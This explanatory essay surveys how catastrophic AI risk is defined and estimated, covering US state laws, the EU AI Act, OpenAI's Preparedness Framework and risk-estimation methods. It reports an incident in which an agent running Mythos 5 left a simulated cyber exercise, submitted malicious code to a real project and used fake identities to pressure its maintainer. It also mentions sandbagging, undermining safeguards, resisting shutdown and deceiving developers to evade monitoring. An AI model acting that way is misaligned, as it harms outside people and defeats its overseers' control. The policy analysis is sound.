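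Even so, an inability argument based on the February results would have been out of date by April. Outside review takes longer than that. METR published its review of the misalignment section more than three months after the date the assessment described, and its review of the research section almost four months after that date. By the time a reader learns that experts agree a model is too weak to be dangerous, the developer may well be using a stronger one.

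### Keeping exposure low

A developer whose model is no longer weak can reduce misuse by limiting who can use it. To calculate expected harm, Anterola and colleagues assign an exposure score of 1 to a model that anyone can use online. Models with restricted access score below 1, and models with downloadable weights can score above it, partly because users can remove the safeguards. The scores are illustrative guesses, but their order makes sense.

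Limited access ends when the developer releases the model more widely, someone steals the weights, or a competitor publishes something equally capable. The developer can't control what competitors publish, so a careful release policy may delay wide access by only a few months.

Restricting public access does much less to prevent harm from misalignment. A misaligned model could do the most damage where it has the most access, which is often inside the company that made it. Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from outside use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The staff building its next models had also been using Model 2, which wasn't available to the public. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

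### A barrier that held

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. The institute had been giving AI agents a security exercise in a simulated network. It had left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

One agent, running on Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm in the real world, according to its *Incident Report*.

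The institute reviewed 122 runs of the exercise with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. The tenth case was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

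AISI stressed that the conditions were unusual. The public couldn't use the models in that configuration, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. In other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. The institute also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October it reported that the rate of attacks did not fall when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

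So the model was capable of trying, and the open internet exposed a great many people to it. Harm stayed low because barriers held, but those barriers were mostly people. One was the maintainer, and another was a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

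Human vigilance is a real barrier, but it protects less well as the number of attempts grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers catch 99 of every 100 malicious submissions. A single attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. If agents make 100 separate attempts and the reviewers stay just as careful, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The institute also concluded that it had been too slow to revisit its own decision to accept the risk of internet access, which it had made when testing earlier, weaker models. It now requires a specific reason before giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Other organisations will probably make the same mistake, since even one that specialises in measuring AI capabilities kept relying on limits that newer models no longer had.

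### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on who is using a model, for what, and with which protections around it, so asking whether a model is safe is usually the wrong question. Their best-known example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters.

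The July incident gives them some support. The setting made the attack possible, and a maintainer with no connection to the model or its developer stopped it. But the models in that exercise behaved very differently in broadly similar settings. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, and the other six models did so in about 1% of theirs. An uneven share of faulty task descriptions might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The phishing example also assumes that the bad intention comes from a human. When the model picks the target, its tendencies are part of the danger, and the people who need the defences may not know they need them.

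Safety engineers would accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since a proper safety case always specifies a setting. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases partly for neglecting the setting. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases, they argue, come close to resting on the claim that a finished model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it before release. In one published inability argument about cyberattacks, they found a claim that the system posed no risk of new kinds of attack, followed directly by test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. The model's failure on those tests supports the claim only if someone also explains why a model that fails them couldn't succeed in the real world.

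Researchers disagree about what counts as a hazardous event, which also affects what a safety case has to cover. One influential proposal counts only large-scale devastation, while another includes the mere ability to help someone make a weapon. Under the narrower definition, the July attack on the software project might not belong in a safety case, because it hurt nobody and the project may have been too small for the attack to cause a disaster. An engineer keeping a hazard log would record it as a near miss and ask what would have happened if the maintainer had been less careful.

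## Where do AI laws and company policies draw the line?

A legislature that wants companies to manage catastrophic risk has to define it, even if researchers still disagree about what counts as a hazardous event. Three American states define it in almost the same words, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bostrom and Ćirković give 10 million deaths as an example of a global catastrophe. OpenAI's figure lies between the two, and the European Union doesn't set one.

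### The American definition

California came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the definition that the other two states later adopted. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm of that size. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

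- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Fifty-one serious injuries meet the definition's threshold for harm, even if nobody dies. But the harm must also come from a model doing one of the three things on the list, however many people are hurt. Giving thousands of patients bad advice about their medicines is not on the list, so the definition doesn't cover it.

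The single-incident condition narrows the definition further. Suppose a gang's AI agents steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people without any human supervision. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the thefts meet the definition only if they count as one incident. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might have to decide.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage, so losses from a stock market panic don't count toward the $1 billion threshold. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This exclusion is sensible for a fact in a textbook, but it is much less clear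 whether it covers a working plan that a model assembles from a hundred scattered public facts, since the plan itself was not public.

The law sets no numerical threshold for probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is material. Justice Stevens didn't set a precise threshold for "significant" in the benzene case either, but he at least gave examples of risks that would and wouldn't qualify.

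New York eventually adopted California's definition. Its original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the line at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment adopted California's term, its lower figure and its single-incident condition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also has the same exclusions, including the one for share prices. California's bill had once referred to more than 100 deaths as well, an analysis for the California State Assembly shows. Since both states changed their figures, the round numbers were probably set more by negotiation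 than by calculation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What happens above the line

In these states, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies have to write about, and none of the states makes it illegal for a model to pose such a risk. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them and reduces the risk. The company chooses the thresholds, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework.

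Singer, Bateman and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026). The California law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. Illinois has gone further on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent safety audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits.

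A threshold of 50 casualties is easier to defend because crossing it leads to paperwork. If the danger turns out to be modest, the company has lost only some staff time.

The laws also limit which companies have these duties, using criteria that have little to do with the size of the harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company could build a model just as dangerous with less computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

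Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", which mostly have a lower threshold. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a model or from theft of its weights. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. California generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

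Even so, the July 2026 attack on an open-source project probably doesn't meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, and Mythos 5 aimed its deception at the project's maintainer, while the definition covers deception aimed at the model's developer.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

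The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats those conditions as essential and adds six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk:

- It grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only above some level of capability.
- It grows with the number of people who use the model.
- It can happen faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off further harms.
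- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events could trigger it.

Most items on this list, such as concentration, cascades and irreversibility, separate catastrophes from ordinary accidents. A list like this can cover harms that a death toll misses. The code names four risks that companies must always assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, need not kill anyone and has no counterpart in the three American definitions.

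The drawback is that the list is vague. Two honest assessors could go through all of it and disagree about whether a risk is systemic, whereas they could at least agree on whether 51 people had died. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, but companies that sign it must do more than publish a framework. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the code's vice-chairs, explains that they must specify their own criteria for an acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

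### OpenAI's five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets five criteria for deciding which dangers deserve the company's closest attention. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it filters out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm | Vague fears with no mechanism |
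| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers nobody yet knows how to test for |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Individual accidents and most fraud |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Harms that people could already do just as easily |
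| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt immediately, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that society can still correct |

A model that let a novice make a biological weapon would meet the "net new" criterion, even though experts could make such weapons long before 2021, because the novice couldn't have done it before. The last criterion contains an "or", so a slow harm can still qualify if nobody can stop it.

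Four of OpenAI's five criteria concern how bad or how new the danger is, while "measurable" concerns the state of the testing methods. A danger can be just as serious when nobody has a good test for it, so this criterion could exclude the least understood dangers. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a second list, of "research categories", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. The list includes a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, one that undermines its own safeguards, and one that can copy itself and resist shutdown. Such abilities would make the other measurements unreliable, so it matters a good deal whether OpenAI researches them or only lists them.

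In 2025 three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI set two levels of ability, or *capability thresholds*, called "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and to halting further development at Critical until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

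OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with the law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, and it states that the *Preparedness Framework* remains in use and may define catastrophic risk differently. The $1 billion threshold is lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s financial threshold by a factor of at least a hundred, but the tests for biological weapons are nearly the same. The legal document's middle tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, and its top tier repeats the Critical threshold. The harm figure therefore helps determine which risks are covered but has had little influence on when OpenAI acts, which depends mainly on the capability thresholds.

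### Four cases

The table shows how the definitions differ when applied to the same four events: a year of American road deaths, one crash that kills 60 people, a software outage that costs $2 billion, and a pandemic from an engineered virus. The first three are ordinary events that can happen without AI, and none of the four would fall under any of these rules unless a frontier model was involved. In these hypothetical examples, a frontier model drove the cars, wrote the faulty software or helped to design the virus.

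| Case | The three state laws | OpenAI's five criteria | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of US road deaths, about 36,640 | No, because the deaths come from thousands of incidents | No, because road deaths on this scale are not new | Probably not, because ordinary crashes aren't specific to advanced models |
| One crash that kills 60 | Not if it was an accident | No, because it kills too few | Probably not, for the same reason |
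| A $2 billion software outage | Not if it was an accident | No, because the loss is too small | Possibly, if the fault spread through many companies |
| An engineered pandemic | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Yes | Yes |

The year of road deaths has by far the largest toll of the first three rows, but it fails in all three columns. The toll is large enough for the state laws, but they require the deaths to come from a single incident. OpenAI's severity threshold has no such condition, and 36,640 deaths easily exceed "thousands", but the risk is not new, since people were dying on the roads at that rate well before 2021.

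More surprisingly, the crash doesn't count. Its sixty deaths exceed the states' threshold, but an accident isn't one of the three listed behaviours, even when a frontier model is driving. The crash would count if the model had escaped its developer's control, or had driven into a crowd in a way that would be murder for a human driver. In practice, the states' line depends at least as much on what the model did as on how many people it hurt.

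The outage came from a faulty update, which isn't a cyberattack. Even if it were, much of the $2 billion loss would be lost sales and wasted working hours, and the laws count damage to property or loss of it. They define property to include intangible things, so data would probably qualify, but a cancelled flight may not. The loss is also far below OpenAI's threshold, at about a hundredth of even $200 billion.

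Only the pandemic meets every definition, and the definitions disagree about all the smaller cases. The pandemic's deaths would occur over months and in many countries, but they would all follow from one release of the virus, so they would most naturally count as a single incident. A developer might still argue that the pandemic doesn't count because its model gave the attacker only public information.

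### How much risk will a company accept?

A *risk threshold* sets how much risk is too much, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. Companies seldom publish a risk threshold that anyone could check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that none of the 12 companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability.

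Some companies described the harms they wanted to prevent without specifying an acceptable probability. OpenAI had a figure for severe harm, but it was unclear what chance of such harm the company would accept. The AI company xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, also without a probability, and gave no equivalent for loss of control. Meta described outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. None of the companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

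The low scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company that does more than it promises would score badly. They took their standard from earlier work by a team that included three of them, and that standard draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the finding about probability hardly depends on the scoring, because anyone can check the documents for the number.

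In the policy versions that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on capability thresholds. Anthropic had several levels with different safeguards. Among other things, it aimed to make it highly unlikely that its models would consistently give users help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Google DeepMind mostly had a single critical level for each danger. It covered more kinds of danger than any other company, including manipulation, but linked its levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It set no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment because it considered its thresholds there still exploratory.

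Companies can also change the list of dangers in their policies, so it is useful to have a legal definition that they can't revise alone. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, two months before it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking ability. California's law still requires the company to publish a framework that covers catastrophic cyberattacks by unsupervised models.

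Some frameworks also let the standard depend on competitors. Anthropic's said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little extra risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning is correct for a single company, since a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use a rival's model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools of 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models.

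In Britain, the House of Commons business committee's November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, calls for definitions of both the harms and the acceptable risks. The American states have defined the harms but let companies decide which risks are acceptable.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would use nearly the same figures as the state laws, but for the much more drastic step of blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could do this only if the model could kill or seriously injure about 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

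Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would test companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them as long as this didn't affect their independence. An evaluator who found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

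TechSpot mocked the threshold, saying that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't "really a problem". It also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and that the company had been advocating its proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June.

The joke about 49 deaths is a weak objection, since any cut-off has cases just below it, and a company whose product kills 49 people can still face lawsuits and prosecution. But the threshold would have greater consequences under the draft than under the state laws. In California, a danger below the threshold is only exempt from some reporting duties. Under the draft, the government could not stop a release because of such a danger, and the ban on action by other agencies would leave no obvious fallback.

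The court procedure matters more than the figure. It would protect companies from an official who blocks a model on a hunch. That concern is reasonable, because an unnecessary ban could keep a useful system from millions of people. But the procedure would also put the burden of proof on the government, as Stevens did with benzene, and the government would need its evidence before the harm occurred. For a danger with no precedent, that evidence would consist largely of capability tests, so the number of models the government could block would depend on how "could" in the bill is interpreted. It might be able to block a great many if the word only means "is able to", but hardly any if it means "probably will".

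## How can the risk of a disaster that has never happened be estimated?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to convince a judge that a model could cause a disaster before one had happened. A company that set itself a limit on acceptable risk would also need an estimate to compare with that limit. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Analysts have tried breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each, asking experts for probabilities, and writing detailed scenarios for insurers to price.

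### What a clean record can rule out

OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe since. If the yearly chance of one is a constant p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴, which drops to 5% only when p reaches 53%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record alone can't rule out a yearly risk of one in two. For much longer records, the 3/n rule used for self-driving cars approximates this upper bound, where n is the number of years without a catastrophe. After 300 such years, the bound would be about 1% a year, which most people would still find alarming.

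Even this gives the record too much weight, because p has surely changed. Today's models can do many things that the first ChatGPT could not. And if harm has a heavy tail, the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst still to come. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the assumption that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. A clean record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which it didn't occur.

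### Breaking a disaster into steps

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to build up the risk from its parts. They wanted a common minimum standard for AI companies, which word their capability thresholds so differently that outsiders can hardly compare them. For each kind of attack, they calculate the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

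They do this for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then add up the differences for all kinds of attack and adjust for how the developer releases the model, using the exposure scores mentioned earlier, where 1 means anyone can use the model online.

Here is the calculation for one kind of attack, with invented numbers:

- Without AI: 10,000 attempts × 10% × $1 million = $1 billion a year
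- With AI: 12,000 attempts × 15% × $1 million = $1.8 billion a year
- Added harm: $800 million a year

If the developer gives access only to vetted customers and this cuts exposure to 0.05, the added harm falls to $40 million. If the developer publishes the weights and exposure doubles, the added harm rises to $1.6 billion.

### A tentative answer for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure. Then they estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it. These additions totaled $67.9 billion a year.

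Most of the inputs are their own guesses, as they readily acknowledge, and the total can move a long way when one of them changes:

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| Existing criminals also succeed more often | About $164 billion |
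| Break-ins at large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | About $52 billion |
| Defensive AI stops three quarters of the added simple attacks | $30.7 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.3 billion |

The two rows marked "about" come from putting different inputs into the paper's equation. The central estimate counts only the extra attacks. In the invented example, it would include the $300 million of damage from the 2,000 additional attempts, but not the added damage from the original 10,000 succeeding more often. The 60% comes from the simulated 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied separate estimates for each phase of a break-in, they got 8.4%, a seventh as much, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

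Every row but the last is far above $1 billion, the reference figure they take from the state laws. They therefore put most weight on the conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They are probably right, but the conclusion is modest, because any model that increased the $500 billion of harm from cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed that figure. They are much less sure about vetted access. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and nobody has measured whether existing safeguards do that.

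The total also depends little on whether the model can complete the 32-step attack, its most alarming ability. For a model that never completes it, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion, because nearly three quarters of the central estimate comes from phishing and other simple, high-volume crimes. Defenders probably also benefit most from AI against these crimes, but the central estimate doesn't count that benefit. Anterola and colleagues sensibly propose requiring extra safeguards once a model completes the whole attack even once under fixed test conditions, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figure.

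The total is also hard to compare with $1 billion because the state laws count the damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of crime. At the assumed cost of $10,000 per successful phishing attack, the $19.2 billion attributed to extra phishing would come from nearly two million separate thefts, each far below the legal threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the comparison only as a rough guide to scale. The mismatch can also hide a danger. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack has an expected harm of $100 million, well below $1 billion, even though the attack itself would do a hundred times the damage set by the legal threshold.

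Events could prove the cyber estimate wrong, which is a strength. If a model of this class became freely available and losses from cybercrime didn't rise, the estimate was too high. But a rise of $68 billion would be hard to detect when the total could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Repeating the same survey of victims every year would help, since its errors would probably be similar each time.

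### Why the method stalls on biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological weapons but did not produce an estimate. Data exist on how often cyberattacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. For sophisticated biological attacks, the modern record contains practically no attempts, nobody has observed the whole chain of steps succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes.

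Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a chain shows which evidence is missing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of three later stages that require materials and laboratory skill. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1³, or 1 in 2,000. A chatbot that made the planning perfect would only double that chance, while tools that doubled the chance of success at each practical stage would multiply it by eight. The overall chance also depends on how many ways there are to get through each stage. If the attacker could try three independent routes through one stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting through that stage would be about 27%.

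Most existing tests measure planning and knowledge, and models already score close to the maximum on some of the planning tests. Evidence on whether models help with a whole attack is limited and mixed. In a 2024 experiment, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a language model and those made with the internet alone. In later trials by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2, but the newer Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model that recognised the trial might have given less help than it could.

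The lack of an estimate doesn't mean that the risk is small. Researchers can test single stages under controlled conditions and correct those parts of the estimate, but a period without an attack would be weak evidence about the total risk. Ten years without an attack are 90% likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9% likely if it is 1 in 10,000.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose tracking the speed of progress rather than estimating harm, because the development has no precedent and could cause harm in many ways. A company would cross their threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for three months or more. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days up to the release of Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can check such a threshold,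 but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

### Asking the experts

When data are lacking, analysts usually turn to expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and environmental damage. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

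For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. These were the levels for physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
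| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Even with pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

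The "catastrophic" level behind these numbers covers very different things. If preventing one death is worth about $10 million, the financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. By Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, losses from the extra cybercrime caused by a single public model would pass $100 billion in about 18 months. An expert who had cumulative losses in mind could therefore expect a catastrophe without imagining any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the harms exceed that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a $50 billion loss would fall.

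The averages can mislead too. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%, although nine of the ten think the risk is far lower. Saeri and colleagues report means, and their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

A reader also can't add the risks together, as the study warns. Suppose 18 risks each have exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they would all come from the same event, it is 10%. Not knowing how the risks are linked also makes the study hard to refute. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would count against the estimates if the risks were independent, since it would have only a 15% chance, but it would be likely if they were closely linked.

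### Which experts?

Saeri and colleagues recruited some of their panel through a public form, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than the question does. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023, AI experts debated with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

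Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, much lower than the Delphi study's figures. However, at least one tournament counted only events that kill about 800 million people, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

Superforecasters have a proven record, which is a good reason to listen to them, but their record on AI is poor. Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress can now be checked. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts thought it unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July of that year. The superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than the AI experts had.

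This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure on extinction, but it doesn't show that the experts' figure is right. Those questions were about AI progress, and a person can badly underestimate how fast AI improves while being right that it won't kill everyone. The extinction forecasts run to 2100, and no one could score them if extinction occurred.

### Pricing disasters that insurers have only imagined

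A panel can rate only the risks on its list, and a chain of steps covers only a disaster that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, tries to address this. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They want people to imagine disasters in the last group sooner than they otherwise would. In their process, one team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the result, and the process starts again with a new scenario.

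A mathematical model shows how much risk someone misses by relying on experience alone. If underwriters estimate that an imagined disaster has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $400 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst with only a one in four chance of thinking of that disaster would, on average, leave out $1.5 billion of this. The result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If they are too high, each new scenario makes the total less accurate.

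Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggerated scenarios, and argue that keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters apart lets the underwriters be sceptical of a frightening story. That is sensible, but their argument also depends on underwriters making smaller errors about probability as the imagined calamity gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest calamities.

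American terrorism insurers already estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government copy this approach for AI. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made insurers wary of covering terrorism. Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to answer a yearly "data call" from the Treasury, and at least 90% respond. In recent years each call has described a new hypothetical attack in detail and asked insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for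 up to a week. The estimated loss from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion.

The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and draws on far more firms than a private exercise could. The Treasury expected more than 700 insurers to take part in 2017, while 57 firms joined the scenario exercises of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. Even if the loss figures are poor, writing the scenarios can reveal weaknesses that could be fixed now.

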